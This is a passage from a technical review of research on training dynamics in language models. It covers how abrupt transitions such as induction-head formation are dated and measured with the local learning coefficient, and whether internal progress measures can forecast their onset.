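where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, ℓ_post is the loss after learning, Δ is the size of the drop, τ is the step at its centre and λ is its sharpness. Many tokens had early drops and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly following a power law. Together, these drops closely reproduced the smooth decline of the total loss.

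Suppose the loss on each token drops instantly when the model learns it, and the share of tokens still unlearned after t steps is proportional to t^(−0.3). Each doubling of training steps then cuts that share by 19%, and the average loss falls smoothly.

A good fit doesn't prove that each token's loss falls suddenly, because a logistic curve with a small λ also fits a slow decline. Two other findings by Wang and colleagues are more persuasive. The same token's loss dropped at a similar time in runs with different seeds, and early and late drops had similar shapes when aligned by their centres.

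Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that one token may depend on several skills learned at different times, so even its own loss can look smooth. They therefore split each example's change in loss among directions in the space of weights. To a first approximation, the part that belongs to a direction b is

(slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

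One method splits the change in each example's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in the model's parameter space. It corrects each part for curvature, adds it up over training, and groups examples whose curves change together. When a small model learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed the digit positions, and grouping them by their curves along single directions also revealed the skill of carrying a digit.

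Induction is unusual because its transition is visible in the total loss. The total still understates the change, because predictions get worse for tokens that break an earlier pattern, and this offsets some of the improvement on other tokens. A smooth loss curve later in training is weak evidence that no other ability is forming abruptly. But researchers who search thousands of curves for sudden drops will find some by chance, so a drop is more convincing if it recurs in another training run.

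### Rules for dating the rise

Aoyama and colleagues list two rules from earlier work for dating the transition: the step where the score rises fastest, and the first step where it passes a threshold. They use the first knot instead, which is the point where the fitted lines for the initial plateau and the rise meet. Kangaslahti and colleagues place the start of a breakthrough at the point of greatest acceleration, where the change over the next interval exceeds the change over the previous one by the most.

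The table shows the results of applying these rules to a logistic curve that reaches half its final height at 1,000 updates and takes about 440 updates to climb from 10% to 90% of that height. The strong head ends with a prefix-matching score of 1.0 and the weak head with 0.6. The knot is calculated assuming that the fitted lines for the initial and final plateaus are flat.

| Rule | Strong head (updates) | Weak head (updates) |
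|---|---|---|
| First knot | 740 | 740 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 780 | 840 |
| Greatest acceleration | 870 | 870 |
| Steepest slope | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,160 |

The dates for a single curve can differ by more than half, far more than the 10% spread between seeds, so a forecast from a law fitted to first knots is not directly comparable with a date from a threshold.

A fixed threshold also confuses when a head forms with how strong it eventually becomes. Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches led to weaker induction heads by the end of training. A threshold of 0.5 would date those heads too late and understate the benefit of large batches.

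Two of the other rules, the steepest slope and the greatest acceleration, are sensitive to noise because both depend on differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The knot is fitted to the whole curve and doesn't depend on its height, so it suits comparisons between runs best. But the fit produces a knot even if no induction head has formed, so Aoyama and colleagues first excluded models whose scores were no better than chance.

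### Abruptness as a ratio

As in the toy case, the most useful definition of "abrupt" is a rise that is short compared with the wait before it. In the table, the rise is the time a score takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total change, and the wait is the time it takes to get halfway. Their ratio does not depend on the length of the run.

| Case | Climb divided by wait |
|---|---|
| Exponential approach to the final value, with no plateau | 3.2 |
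| Straight-line rise from the first step | 1.6 |
| Attention over 75 positions, with a steadily rising attention score | 1.0 |
| Two-factor solvable model, starting weights of 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Ten-token exact match, with per-token accuracy rising steadily from 0 to 1 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy over 50,257 tokens, with a steadily rising logit | 0.16 |
| Three-factor solvable model, starting weights of 0.01 | 0.02 |

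Under both harsh metrics, a steady improvement looks more abrupt than the real plateau in the two-factor model. A sharp accuracy curve therefore can't confirm that theory, and researchers should test it with a continuous measure.

The ratio can also change when the steepness of the curve doesn't. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, larger batches made the rise happen earlier but had no consistent effect on its slope per update. Unless the lower final scores shortened the rise enough to compensate, it was therefore longer relative to the wait, and the transition became less abrupt by this measure. Longer contexts made the rise both earlier and steeper.

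In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the change happens in a window of roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. If that window is the climb from 10% to 90%, with the halfway point at 2 billion, the ratio of the climb's width to its halfway point is 1.0. Summing the learning rate instead of counting tokens, to adjust for warmup, raises the ratio to about 1.5. Both figures may be too high because the window probably includes the slow beginning and end of the change. If the climb filled only the middle half of the window, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.8.

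So the transition is short compared with the whole run, but perhaps not compared with the wait before it. All four estimates are far from the 0.02 that the three-factor model gives under gradient flow. They don't rule out three factors, though, because the same model gives 0.64 when sign descent is used to approximate Adam's steps.

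## Does the geometry of the loss mark the stages of training?

All these dating rules need a score for the ability that emerges, so researchers have to know in advance what to look for. The local learning coefficient avoids this choice because it is a property of the loss itself. It describes how freely the weights can change around a given point without raising the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used it to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. (They first posted the work as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.)

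### Low-loss volume near a minimum

The local learning coefficient, λ, is defined at a minimum of the loss. As e shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within e of that minimum shrinks in proportion to e^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

For a single weight with loss w², the loss is within e of the minimum when w lies between −√e and √e. That interval has length 2e^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2e^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. Making e 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second only by a factor of 10.

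When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, their coefficients add. A weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing, and d weights that each have their own squared term contribute d/2. The coefficient therefore behaves like half of an effective parameter count. Increasing the curvature of a squared term does not change its coefficient. The interval for 100w² is ten times narrower than the one for w², but both shrink at the same rate, so the coefficient is 1/2 in both cases.

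In the toy case with loss ½(1 − uv)², doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged. The loss is therefore lowest along a curve, and only moving off the curve raises it. The learning coefficient on the curve is 1/2, although the model has two weights.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Researchers cannot calculate this volume directly for a model with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues used an estimator developed by Edmund Lau and colleagues, which starts from a checkpoint w\*, lets the weights wander at random nearby, and measures how much the loss rises:

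λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w\*)

Here nβ controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. At each step, the sampler moves the weights slightly down the gradient on one batch, pulls them back towards w\* with strength γ, and adds random noise. If many directions leave the loss almost unchanged, the noise raises the loss only slightly and the estimate is low. Without the pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, and multiplying by nβ gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

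The pull distorts these values. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ ≈ 22 and γ = 100 for their two-layer language model. With those settings, the formula gives 0.15 for w² and 0.49 for 100w², so the estimate depends on curvature even though the true coefficient does not. The estimate still detects changes that ordinary curvature statistics miss. In the regression model described below, it revealed four stage boundaries, while the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) revealed only one of them.

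Other settings can also make the estimate fail. It explodes if the gradient term is too strong and doesn't converge if the step size is too small. If the pull is too weak, the weights can move to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. The method also takes a lot of compute. Estimating the coefficient at all checkpoints of the language model took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 to train it, although later runs with fewer samples took much less.

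### Five stages in a small language model

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and 3.36 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on a subset of the Pile for 50,000 updates, each on about 100,000 tokens. They smoothed the curve of estimated coefficients and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

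| Stage | Updates | Tokens (billions) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began using position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.1 | No significant change found |

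In-context learning here means the loss-based score of Olsson and colleagues. The previous-token heads' scores kept rising during the fourth stage. The loss curve does not clearly show the boundaries between stages, so the coefficient adds information.

The boundaries match the changes in ability well but not exactly. With enough measurements, one can find some change in almost any interval, although the scores for induction heads and in-context learning come from earlier work. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the tolerance for a near-zero slope, and whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm. With those choices fixed, the first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds, and the fifth stage split further in three of them.

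A boundary in the coefficient can mark different changes in different architectures. A one-layer model and the two-layer model both finished learning word-pair statistics and began using position after 900 updates, but this was the second boundary for the one-layer model and the first for the two-layer model.

The stages also test the law fitted by Aoyama and colleagues. For batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the law predicts that induction heads start to form after about 1,400 updates. In this model they formed after 8,500 or more, about six times as late. The law predicts timing well for the models it was fitted to, which had at least 50 million parameters. It may fail here because this model is much smaller, has no MLPs, or uses an unusual position encoding and a 5,000-token vocabulary.

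### Stages after in-context learning has emerged

The second model of Hoogland and colleagues is a regression transformer with MLPs and 51,717 parameters. Each sequence contains up to eight input-output pairs generated by a new hidden vector. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict zero, the best guess without any context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the context.

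Solvable linear attention models with small starting weights output predictions near zero from the start of training. They therefore begin on the plateau that the transformer has to reach, and have no counterpart to its first stage. The transformer acquired in-context learning in a single stage, which is compatible with the linear theory of Zhang and colleagues. That theory gives few separate drops in the loss when all input directions have equal variance and each head is wider than the input, and both conditions held for the transformer.

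The coefficient then fell during two further stages, from step 40,000 to 126,000 and from there to 320,000. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its normalisation layers shrank towards zero, even though the training included no penalty on large weights. When such a weight reaches zero, some of the weights after it stop affecting the output, which would lower the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues think this plausibly explains part of the fall.

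The loss curve clearly showed the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps but not the two later ones. The coefficient was therefore most useful after in-context learning had emerged, and the loss alone would have been enough to determine when it emerged in this model.

### Following individual heads

A coefficient for the whole model cannot show which part of the model is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of two-layer language model but estimated the coefficient for one head at a time. They varied that head's weights while holding all other weights fixed.

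The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' roles as previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, or heads that memorise common token sequences. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules such as induction ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised more sequences.

Two induction heads had almost identical coefficients when estimated on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient when estimated on computer code. When Wang and colleagues removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that the head had partly specialised in code.

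These results suggest that the transition in a real model combines several changes that appear as one in a single-head theory. They don't show independently when each change happened, because Wang and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour at the end of training and grouped them using the complete curves. The researchers also trust the estimates to rank heads correctly, but don't claim that the values are accurate.

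### Why a better solution might come later

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. In Bayesian inference, the data determine a probability distribution over possible weights, called the posterior. After n examples, the region around a solution with loss ℓ and coefficient λ has a "free energy" of approximately

F ≈ n·ℓ + λ·ln n

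and the posterior concentrates in the region where F is lowest. The loss term grows faster than the coefficient term. A simple, inaccurate solution can therefore win at first and lose to a complex, accurate one later. Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 50 higher. The preference switches when n/ln n reaches 5,000, or at about 54,500 examples. If the difference in loss is only 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000.

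Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used this trade-off to explain an ability that appears and then fades. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression problems whose hidden vectors came from a fixed set of M. A model can solve these problems in two ways. Ridge regression estimates the hidden vector from the examples in the context and also works for new vectors. The memorising solution averages the M known vectors, weighted by how well each fits the context. At their noise level, a vector whose total squared error is 0.5 higher than another's gets 14% as much weight.

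Models with M between 16 and 128 first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising solution. Their loss on new vectors was lowest at about step 2,600 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128. Models with M of 362 or more approached ridge regression and stayed there.

The estimated coefficients partly support the explanation. The memorising solution's coefficient rose with M and passed ridge regression's at around the values of M where the temporary ridge solution began to appear. But it stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. Bayesian theory also implies that a model should eventually stop using ridge regression for any finite M, but the models with large M never did.

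Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficients only for fully trained models, so they did not observe the trade-off during training. Models may also learn ridge regression first simply because gradient descent finds it sooner. Singh and colleagues' model of competing strategies produces a similar rise and fall from differences in learning speed and final loss, without using the coefficient.

### Plateaus are saddles, not minima

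Watanabe's formula compares minima, but the plateaus in solvable attention models occur near saddle points. At the saddle of the toy model, about half of the nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle. The low-loss volume therefore doesn't shrink to zero as e does, and the definition of the coefficient no longer applies.

The estimator still returns a number at such points. With the language model's settings, it would give about −0.05 on the toy model's plateau, −0.9 halfway through the climb, and 0.15 at the minimum. It is negative during the climb because the sampler drifts towards lower loss. An estimated coefficient can therefore change at a transition without measuring the quantity the theory defines. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they call the reason an open problem.

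Even at a true minimum, the coefficient does not determine how long training takes to reach it. The two-factor and three-factor toy models both have a coefficient of 1/2 at their minima, but from the same small starting weights, the three-factor model takes far longer to get halfway there. The Bayesian account predicts almost no wait in either case because, if the toy loss is a negative log-likelihood, the free energy after ten examples is already lower at the minimum (about 1.2) than on the plateau (about 5).

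The wait comes from the path that gradient descent takes, which the posterior ignores. Two other studies describe that path more directly:

- *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) examines the loss of transformers that must predict each token from several preceding ones. Solutions that use fewer preceding tokens are nearly stationary points, which explains why training can stay near them for a long time.
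- *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the loss to a surface over two numbers, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching. The surface is flat near zero, has a sharp cliff where both numbers are about 1, and then flattens again. These flat regions correspond to the plateaus before and after the abrupt drop.

The second study assumes that all other weights adjust quickly to their best values. Its loss surface can explain why the loss drops suddenly, but predicting the training step at which this happens still requires equations for how the two numbers grow.

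### A transition in data instead of time

*Phase Transitions in Attention* applies Bayesian theory directly to previous-token heads, which it calls copy heads. A one-layer model receives a sequence of random tokens and must output the preceding token at each position. The theory describes the model's attention as a mixture of uniform attention and attention to the previous token, and calculates the most probable mixture for a given number of training sequences, P.

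With softmax attention, the theory's effective landscape has two valleys. More data deepens the one with strong attention to the previous token, and the most probable attention pattern jumps to that valley when it becomes the deeper one. The number of training sequences needed for the jump grows roughly as L·ln²L, where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens requires about three times as many sequences. Linear attention first learns to attend evenly to the whole context, then shifts towards the previous token gradually, without a jump.

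This transition occurs as the amount of training data varies, not as training time passes. The paper tests it by training separate networks with Adam for different values of P and by sampling weights directly from the posterior. Both methods showed the predicted jump for softmax attention at about 300 sequences. The results for linear attention also followed the theory closely, though the comparison leaves out the Adam-trained networks that got stuck at a higher loss. The paper is inconsistent about how much data linear attention needs to start using the context, giving about 23 sequences in its derivation and about 100 in its experiments.

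Under the theory's scaling assumptions, the most probable solution corresponds to where gradient flow with weight decay ends up. But the training trajectories do not follow the slope of the theory's effective landscape, so the theory does not predict how many steps training takes to get there.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* concludes that the softmax transition gives no warning and is therefore intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. That conclusion applies to a series of fully trained models with increasing P. A language model usually sees new text at every update and does not settle into the best solution for the data seen so far, so its internals could change gradually before its attention patterns do. Hoogland and colleagues found signs of this during the second stage. The heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to write to and read from shared directions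 in the residual stream before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any measurable sign of the circuit.

### Boundaries found after the fact

None of these studies used the coefficient to predict when a stage would occur. Hoogland and colleagues located the stage boundaries by smoothing a completed curve, which uses checkpoints from before and after each boundary. The slope changes sign when a rise or fall ends, so a researcher updating the curve during training would still need some later checkpoints to confirm the change.

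A fall in the language model's coefficient may be an early sign of induction heads. The coefficient fell during the third stage, between updates 6,500 and 8,500, before the heads formed. Recognising the fall as it began could have given up to 2,000 updates of warning. But the one-layer model's coefficient also fell, between updates 400 and 900, and ordinary one-layer models do not form induction heads. A fall in the coefficient therefore cannot by itself identify which ability is about to appear.

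The evidence also comes from very small models. The language model has about a twentieth as many parameters as the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Hoogland and colleagues report that the computation needed for each estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so testing larger models is feasible, but the estimator would need new settings. In a fair test of forecasting, researchers would fix those settings and the rule for raising an alarm before training starts, then process the checkpoints in order. They would also include one-layer models, to count how often the rule raises an alarm when no induction head follows.

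## Can internal measurements forecast the onset?

A progress measure is a quantity computed from a model's internals or outputs that changes before the model's main score does. The local learning coefficient may be one. Finding such a measure is much easier than forecasting with it, because a researcher who already knows when the score jumped can search many quantities for one that changed earlier.

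### What a forecast requires

A forecast of a transition needs four things:

- a lead time between the alarm and the transition
- a threshold for the alarm that the researcher fixes in advance
- a false-alarm rate, measured on runs in which the ability never appears
- a test on runs that played no part in choosing the measure or the threshold

Any measurement that rises throughout training will cross some level before in-context learning jumps, so an early crossing is little evidence of forecasting ability unless the threshold was fixed in advance. A measurement that moves only once the jump has begun gives no warning, even if it correctly ranks runs from earliest to latest onset.

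False alarms can make an otherwise promising measure unreliable. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) tested an alarm for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. The alarm goes off when the model's log-probabilities stop following a simple linear pattern over time. On new seeds, it preceded grokking in four of five runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps. But it also went off in six of the 12 runs that did not grok, so only four of its ten alarms were correct. On another set of seeds, it rarely went off.

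Measuring a false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability fails to form. For some abilities, such failures occur in ordinary training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that most seeds of a 124-million-parameter model often lack the ability to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. But induction heads form reliably at ordinary settings, so researchers have to create failures, for example by removing all repetition from the training data.

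### Hidden progress in two small problems

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term "progress measure" to work on parity learning. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), each input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. A guess with even one wrong position has no correlation with the label, so partial knowledge doesn't help. Most networks' error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

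The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples each batch contained, so some information about the timing was present from the first step. The networks were also not just searching at random, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million training runs did.

The hidden progress is in the gradient. The gradient for the weight on input x_i depends on the average of label × x_i × the neuron's slope. Because x_i² = 1, label × x_i is a product of k − 1 inputs if x_i is relevant and of k + 1 inputs if it is not. The slope usually correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights get larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For a ReLU neuron with equal weights on 51 inputs, two of them relevant, the gradients for the relevant weights are initially 49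 times as large. But measuring the gap requires knowing which inputs are relevant, which is what the network has to learn.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied transformers that learn to add two numbers a and b modulo p. They took a trained network apart and found that it turns addition into rotation around a circle. It scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves of the form

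cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

for a few frequencies f. All the waves peak at the correct answer. One of their measures, the restricted loss, keeps only these waves in the network's output and recalculates the loss. It starts to improve while the ordinary loss on new examples is still high, which shows that the apparently sudden change follows a gradual one. However, the researchers need the frequencies to calculate it, and they found those in the finished network. Another training run may use different frequencies.

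### Measures from an exactly solved transformer

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, used a solvable model to decide what to measure. (The paper appeared in a volume of workshop proceedings in 2026.) Their transformer has one layer of linear attention with merged keys and queries, and it learns regression problems whose answers are vectors. They assume that the task matrices and the model's weights share the principal components of the inputs. Each component then has its own pair of weights, p and q, which follow

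τ dp/dt = q(1 − s∞pq) and τ dq/dt = p(1 − s∞pq)

Here 1/s∞ is the final value of the product pq, and τ is proportional to 1/s², where s is the component's variance. This is the two-factor equation, which has a logarithmic wait. A component with half the variance takes about four times as long to learn, and the loss falls in steps. In the merged model of Zhang and colleagues, the loss drops only once because all components share a single value weight.

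Because components grow at different speeds, the solution suggests measuring how many directions a weight matrix uses. Mainali and Teixeira use the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i/Σσ_j

where the singular values σ_i measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and one dominant value gives a rank near 1. The rank should dip when the fastest component pulls ahead and recover as the others catch up. A "marginalised" version leaves out components assumed to have been learned already, which makes later dips visible.

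In the solvable model, the effective rank of the learned map can give advance warning. Suppose the product pq starts at 0.0001 for each of two components, and the first component has twice the variance of the second and a final value of 1. By the time the first product has grown a hundredfold, to 0.01, the second has grown only about threefold. The effective rank has fallen from 2 to about 1.15, but only about 2% of the first component's drop in loss has occurred, and half of the wait for that drop remains. The warning is probably shorter in a real attention head, because the weights start with many random directions of similar strength, and a learned direction has to outgrow them before the rank changes much.

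Mainali and Teixeira then measured softmax transformers with one to four layers and no MLPs. In the deeper models, the effective rank dipped before or as in-context learning improved, most clearly in the query-key matrices. In the one-layer model, which did not learn in context, the rank of the output-value matrices rose steadily.

Their other measure, subspace distance, asks whether a matrix M already uses the directions it will use at the end of training:

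min over A of ‖A·M(t) − M(∞)‖

The distance settled early, often before or around when in-context learning emerged. It cannot be used to forecast the onset during training, because calculating it requires the final matrix, M(∞). The formula is also uninformative for a square matrix of full rank, since A can then turn M(t) into the final matrix at any time. It can work for attention heads because their merged matrices have low rank.

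These results are more useful for explaining the onset than for forecasting it. They support the idea that transformers learn in stages along different directions, but the paper sets no alarm threshold and reports neither a numerical lead time nor a false-alarm rate. The one-layer model is the only negative case for in-context learning. Mainali and Teixeira also do not use their waiting-time formula to calculate when the jump occurs in the softmax models. They suggest using the measures to choose when to run behavioural tests, which is less demanding because a false alarm would only lead to an extra test.

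### A signal in individual heads

Xu looked for an early signal in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE by measuring the participation ratio of a head's outputs on 2,000 test sequences. This ratio uses the same formula as the effective rank, but with squared singular values. It is low if the head produces nearly the same output for every sequence and high if the outputs vary in many directions.

In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion, when the head still gave the correct position less attention than the baseline. Xu found that in all ten sampled heads across the three models, the ratio was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head qualified as an induction head, usually one or two checkpoints before.

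These leads are hard to interpret because each model has only about ten checkpoints. The "at or before" criterion counts ties as successes, and two changes between the same pair of checkpoints look simultaneous. In Pythia, the head qualifies at 6.3 billion tokens, an apparent twelvefold lead, but that timing reflects the gap between checkpoints. A strong induction head was already present at 2.1 billion tokens, and if it is the same head, the lead is only about fourfold. No lead can be measured for a head that already qualifies at OLMoE's first checkpoint.

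The signal also isn't specific to induction. Xu chose these heads because they became induction heads, but the ratio also rises two to four checkpoints before a head becomes an attention sink. In the final Pythia model, 58% of the 128 heads are sinks and only three are in the induction circuit. An alarm based on the ratio alone might detect that a head is specialising, but it would probably go off for many heads that never perform induction.

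*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), an earlier preprint by the same author, tests a measure that requires no knowledge of the solution. This "commutator defect" is how far apart the weights end up when gradient steps on two batches are taken in one order and then, from the same starting point, in the other. On two small language tasks, it rose before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. At slow learning rates, the time between the warning and grokking made up 90–97% of the wait. A signal this early may show that a change is coming, but it leaves the timing uncertain unless the lead time is predictable. Xu fitted a formula for the lead time after the runs had finished and did not use it to forecast grokking in new runs.

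### What changes during a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer with linear attention to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. While the loss was flat, the model correctly copied the first number as its first output but tended to repeat one token for the rest. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of neighbouring outputs were the same. The hidden vectors at different positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions.

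Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention, in absolute value, that went to the positions needed for each answer. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and part of the rise came while the loss was barely changing.

They also showed that attention helps determine the length of the plateau. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by ten sped up learning, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 delayed it. When they supplied the final attention weights and embeddings from the start and trained the remaining layers, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the final MLP or embeddings instead did not remove it. These interventions are stronger evidence than a curve that rises early, but the attention measure requires knowing the correct positions in advance.

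Measuring repetition and cosine similarity doesn't require that knowledge, so Gopalani and Hu could check them in language models. They had each model generate eight tokens for each of 100 science questions. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity in the last layer was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

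Large models therefore go through a similar early stage. But the study did not score induction heads in these models, so it doesn't show whether the similarity falls before, during or after they form. A general warning signal based on repetition would also be hard to define. In a task where the correct outputs never repeated consecutively, the model reused a few tokens in different places, and the researchers needed a different measure to detect this.

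### A forecast tested in advance

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to meeting the standard for a forecast. It uses previous-token heads to predict when individual runs will learn induction. The law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to training settings cannot do this, because it predicts the same onset time for every seed at the same settings.

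Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language built from word pairs, with some repetition. A run counted as having learned induction once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The runs reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the times are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 7% of the mean, at the low end of the range estimated from the runs of Aoyama and colleagues.

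The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10, a median of 975 steps before induction emerged. The alarm times ranked the runs almost perfectly by when induction emerged (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, even though Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight.

Howe then set a rule that induction should appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it without changes on new runs. The rule was correct for all ten seeds with a wider model and less repetition, and for nine of ten with a different table of word pairs. Each test also included three runs that could not learn induction, and none of them set off the alarm.

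A fixed delay did not work at every setting, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and induction. The ratio of the alarm step to the induction step was more stable, typically 84% across 80 runs, so Howe changed the forecast to 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. The new rule was correct for all five seeds at a previously untested learning rate, though five successes are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

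The ratio rule is also much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 forecasts onset between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, an interval almost as wide as the full range of the original 30 seeds. The rule therefore adds little at familiar settings, where earlier runs already show when induction is learned, and is more useful at untried ones.

The solvable induction-head model implies a much shorter warning. With 100 pairs, the equations of Muşat and colleagues predict that the last label's attention to the token before it reaches 10% only after about 99% of the wait. Howe found 84% of the wait, which suggests that the theory gets the order of the visible patterns right but not their spacing. The data and the optimiser could both contribute to the difference.

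### When the early sign is misleading

Howe tried to make the rule fail. In the first language, previous-token attention helped a model only when the text contained repetition. When Howe removed the repetition, no previous-token head reached the threshold in any of ten runs. In a second language, the previous token helped to predict the next one. Previous-token heads then formed even in models that could not learn induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten of these runs.

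This supports the idea that previous-token heads form early in natural text because they are useful in themselves. It also means such a head is probably an unreliable sign that induction will follow in a language model. Howe fixed the rule by also requiring a small early improvement in copying at the same test. The combined rule raised no false alarms in the ten difficult runs and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in successful runs. Howe reports no false alarms across all 33 deliberately blocked runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

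In separate experiments on grokking, Howe found a spectral measure that required no knowledge of the solution and seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It then failed a test planned in advance. It raised false alarms in new runs and had mostly been detecting the interventions Howe used to change the timing.

Public checkpoints of models trained on text support the view that previous-token heads form before induction. In small Pythia models, the previous-token score was 0.37 after 1.1 billion training tokens, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint used, the induction score was 0.93. OLMo-2 had previous-token heads after 1 billion tokens but showed no benefit from repetition.

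In the first generation of OLMo, previous-token heads were present at 8 billion tokens, but strong copying appeared only at 12 billion. This makes it more likely that the delay relative to the fitted law is real, although Howe may have used a different OLMo release from Xu. These comparisons are retrospective, and with one run per setting and such large gaps between checkpoints, they cannot test forecasts for individual seeds.

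Howe's prospective evidence covers one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The plans and results are time-stamped, but they are in the author's own public repository rather than an independent registry. Other researchers could test the combined rule on small models trained on ordinary text. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Knowledge needed | Lead time | Largest model tested | Type of test |
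|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier gap | Relevant inputs | None reported | Small networks | Retrospective |
| Restricted loss | Frequencies in the finished network | None reported | Small transformers | Retrospective |
| Effective rank | None, except which components to leave out | Before or during the jump | Four layers, no MLPs | Retrospective |
| Subspace distance | Final weights | Before or during the jump | Four layers, no MLPs | Retrospective |
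| Participation ratio | Which heads become induction heads | Usually one or two checkpoints | OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | Retrospective |
| Commutator defect | None | Up to 97% of the wait | 1.5 million parameters | Retrospective |
| Attention to correct positions | Correct positions | Rises during the plateau | Small transformers | Retrospective |
| Similarity of hidden vectors | None | None reported | OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | Retrospective |
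| Log-probability pattern | None | 1,068 steps, with 50% false alarms | Two layers | Held-out seeds, fixed rule |
| Previous-token score | The head that induction depends on | 975 steps, or about 16% of the wait | Two layers | Prospective |
| Previous-token score with early copying | That head and a test of copying | 1,900 steps | Two layers | Rule fixed in advance |

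## Can these results anticipate capability jumps in frontier training runs?

Howe's rule and the law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to training settings both predict when a single ability emerges, copying by induction heads. If similar forecasts worked for other abilities, developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) could schedule safety tests for when a change was expected. Aoyama and colleagues offer a little evidence that the pattern extends further, citing earlier work in which batch size had a similar effect on when attention patterns that follow sentence structure emerged. They leave open whether the timing of other transitions is also independent of model size.

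### Dating induction heads in a very large run

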